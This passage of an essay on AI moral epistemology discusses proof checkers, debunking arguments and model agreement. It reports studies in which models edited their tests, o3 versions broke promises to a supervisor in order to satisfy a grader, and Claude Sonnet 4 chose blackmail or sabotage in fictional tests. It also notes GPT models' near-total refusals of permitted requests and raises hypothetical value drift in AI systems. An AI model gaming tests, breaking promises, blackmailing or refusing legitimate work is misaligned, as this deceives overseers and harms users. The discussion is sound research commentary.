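A proof that Lean accepts, like any proof, shows only what follows from its axioms. Lean will accept a proof that assumes the continuum hypothesis and another that assumes the hypothesis is false. Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn used Lean to check that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis. A model could earn every available reward and still have no reliable way to choose true axioms, if there is a fact about which are true. Someone also has to check that the statement in Lean expresses the intended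 question.

We could use a proof checker in ethics too. If someone wrote utilitarianism as a set of axioms, Lean could confirm that they imply the father should save the two strangers' children. Other axioms could imply that he should save his daughter. This suggests that the contrast between the two kinds of reward only partly reflects a difference between mathematics and morality. In both subjects, a proof checker can verify what follows from a set of principles but not which principles to start from. Mathematicians can often leave that question open, but the father can't, because he has to decide whom to save.

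One hope is to train AI systems by splitting hard problems into small steps that other systems can check. Dale and Saad think this may work for a 10,000-line proof but not for a debunking argument. A model may be able to check that the argument is valid, but judging its premises involves connected questions in ethics, epistemology and science that nobody knows how to separate.

Some verifiable rewards are also much easier to cheat than Lean. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Automatic tests determined whether each program worked, and both models learned to edit the tests.

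### Learning what the grader wants

A model may keep its promises only because the grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards honesty. As long as the grader does so, the model behaves just like one that keeps promises for other reasons. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models had learned about the grader.

They used versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of a training run that aimed at improving its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then worked on programming tasks in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain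 editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues also ran experiments on harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and OpenAI's leaders, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. All these versions came from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. But the models that had learned to edit their tests also became more responsive to the grader. In one comparison, the average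 effect of the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points to 86.

Human evolution seems to have worked differently. On Street's adaptive link account, selection favored people who repaid favors, but those people came to care about favors and not about selection. Hardly anyone decides whether to feed a neighbor by asking how it will affect their number of descendants. The late version of o3, by contrast, responded to what its training process favored. If a model's moral verdicts depend on the grader in the same way, they are evidence mainly of what the model has learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested conduct and not judgment, so this goes beyond their results.

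They suggest that training produces this behavior because satisfying the grader is a general strategy that earns rewards on many tasks. The toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports the related hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Schechter gave a similar reason for thinking that selection favored general rules of inference. In proof-writing, a general strategy for passing Lean's checks has to produce valid proofs, barring a fault in the checker, whereas a general strategy for satisfying raters has to produce what they approve of, even on questions where they are mistaken.

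### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have studied the effects of including ethical explanations in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time on average.

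They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When they chose the examples using scores from the reward model that Anthropic used for training on human feedback, the results were even worse. They then used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethical obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%.

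Training worked better with an even less direct method, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resisted temptation, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice was crucial. A model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and without this step the rate of misconduct was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test.

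These results are good evidence that learning reasons changes a model's conduct in unfamiliar situations more than learning verdicts does. A moral realist may say we should expect this if the reasons are good, but a bad principle can also apply to many new cases. If the lion-like people wrote a constitution, the same method might teach a model their reasons equally well, though Kutasov and colleagues did not try anything like this. Their tests measured whether the model behaved as Anthropic wanted. An article in Lawfare describes the values in the constitution as "aggressively WEIRD", meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Someone who doubts those values because of their origin has no less reason to doubt them after a model learns to apply them consistently.

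### Which values should an AI system have?

Dale and Saad argue that anyone who chooses values for a powerful AI system has to consider debunking arguments, whichever general approach they take.

Developers might want an AI system to do what people prefer. People may prefer that it consider all the evidence, including evidence about where their values came from, in which case it must assess debunking arguments. If the developers hold a vote instead, they still have to decide whose preferences count. Dale and Saad imagine that people exclude digital minds from the vote because of a bias that evolved to suit our ancestors' opportunities for cooperation. Learning this could undermine the exclusion. Selection may also have shaped our ideas about which voting procedures are fair.

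The developers would still be relying on their own values if they told the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is. The judgment that it should do so is itself a value judgment, so an argument against all our values would apply to it as well.

Dale and Saad think that even a bad debunking argument can matter. They describe an engineer who has misleading evidence that evolution has debunked all her values, and they deny that she should simply give those values to her system. This seems right if the evidence concerns only some of her values, since she can use the others to decide what to do. If it concerns all of them, it also removes her reasons for being cautious. The more practical question is how much a partly convincing argument should affect her. On one view that Dale and Saad discuss, she should follow whichever moral theory she finds most credible, so an argument that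 lowers her confidence in common-sense morality from 70% to 55% makes no difference. On another view, she should weight the stakes under each theory by how likely the theory is to be true, and the change might matter a great deal.

Dale and Saad argue that debunking can undermine particular values even if moral truth depends on our values, as Street's constructivism holds, so we could still go wrong by giving our values to a machine. Suppose a man believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if he reflected on it with full information about how it evolved. On a constructivist view, the evolutionary facts are then evidence that his belief is false, and a system that simply copied his present values would copy the mistake.

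### When an AI system meets the argument

An AI system might also change its values after reading a debunking argument. Dale and Saad consider this a danger even if the argument is unsound, since the system may be persuaded anyway. Their reasoning is hypothetical and does not draw on experiments.

Developers could try to keep such arguments out of the training data, but the premises are scattered through writing about biology, ethics and evidence. A capable system might also notice the gap and infer that its developers were hiding a good reason for it to change its values. Teaching the system to accept good debunking arguments is also risky. A system that learned to reject favoritism toward humans on the grounds that evolution produced it might then reject the special importance of friends and family. It might even look for arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy.

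The system could also apply the argument to itself. Koon imagined learning that aliens had implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient. Something like this is true of an AI system, since people shaped its values and wanted it, among other things, to do as they asked. A debunker who thinks such a discovery should undermine our moral beliefs would have to say it should undermine the system's too.

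Dale and Saad's worry is in tension with the results at Anthropic. Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct seems to make that conduct carry over to new situations, but a model that acts on reasons may also be easier to sway with an argument that those reasons are unsupported. This is a conjecture that neither paper tests.

Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little rather than too much, and that people remain able to correct them. People can later correct a safe system that ignores a good argument, but a powerful system that accepts a bad one could do irreversible harm. They also propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test the idea, they suggest training three copies of a model, one to reason as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as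 a defender of common-sense morality. The copies would see fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing. The copies would not know that the person does not exist.

This protects people only if the members do not all make the same mistake. Three copies of one model share the same training text, so an argument that changes one copy's answer may change the others' too.

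### Is agreement between models evidence?

The same difficulty arises if we treat agreement between AI models as evidence of moral truth. Lazar asks whether we could learn anything about the basis of moral concepts if models trained in different ways came to represent them similarly, but leaves the question open.

Suppose three advisers each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they judge independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is

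0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93.

If two of the models copied the third, the probability is still 0.7. Today's models fall somewhere between copying and independence, because they learn from much of the same human writing and developers increasingly use models to write training examples for other models. Using the 70% figure also assumes part of what the debunker disputes. If human moral beliefs have no connection with the moral facts, agreement among models that learned from those beliefs gives us no reason to think the models are right, however many of them agree.

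Training often seems to explain disagreements between models too. Lazar's group asked models for help getting around unjust or absurd rules, and mixed in requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly everything, while xAI's Grok refused little. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Lazar thinks the GPT models' refusals probably come from OpenAI's written instructions for how its models should behave.

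Sekatskaya compares moral realism with mathematics, where humans, AI systems and extraterrestrials would all accept the same correct proof. She thinks that if moral realism is true, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems will also come to agree about moral values. But she describes another way they could come to agree. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. AI systems that had to cooperate might adopt similar rules for similar reasons. We should therefore expect some agreement whether or not there are moral facts independent of everyone's attitudes.

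Better evidence would come from a system that reached our moral conclusions without learning from human moral writing or human raters, and without gaining anything by cooperating. But it is hard to see why such a system would make moral judgments at all. In mathematics, we can check a proof in Lean instead of counting how many models accept it. If the models all favored the standard axioms of set theory, though, that would again be evidence mainly of what the textbooks contain.
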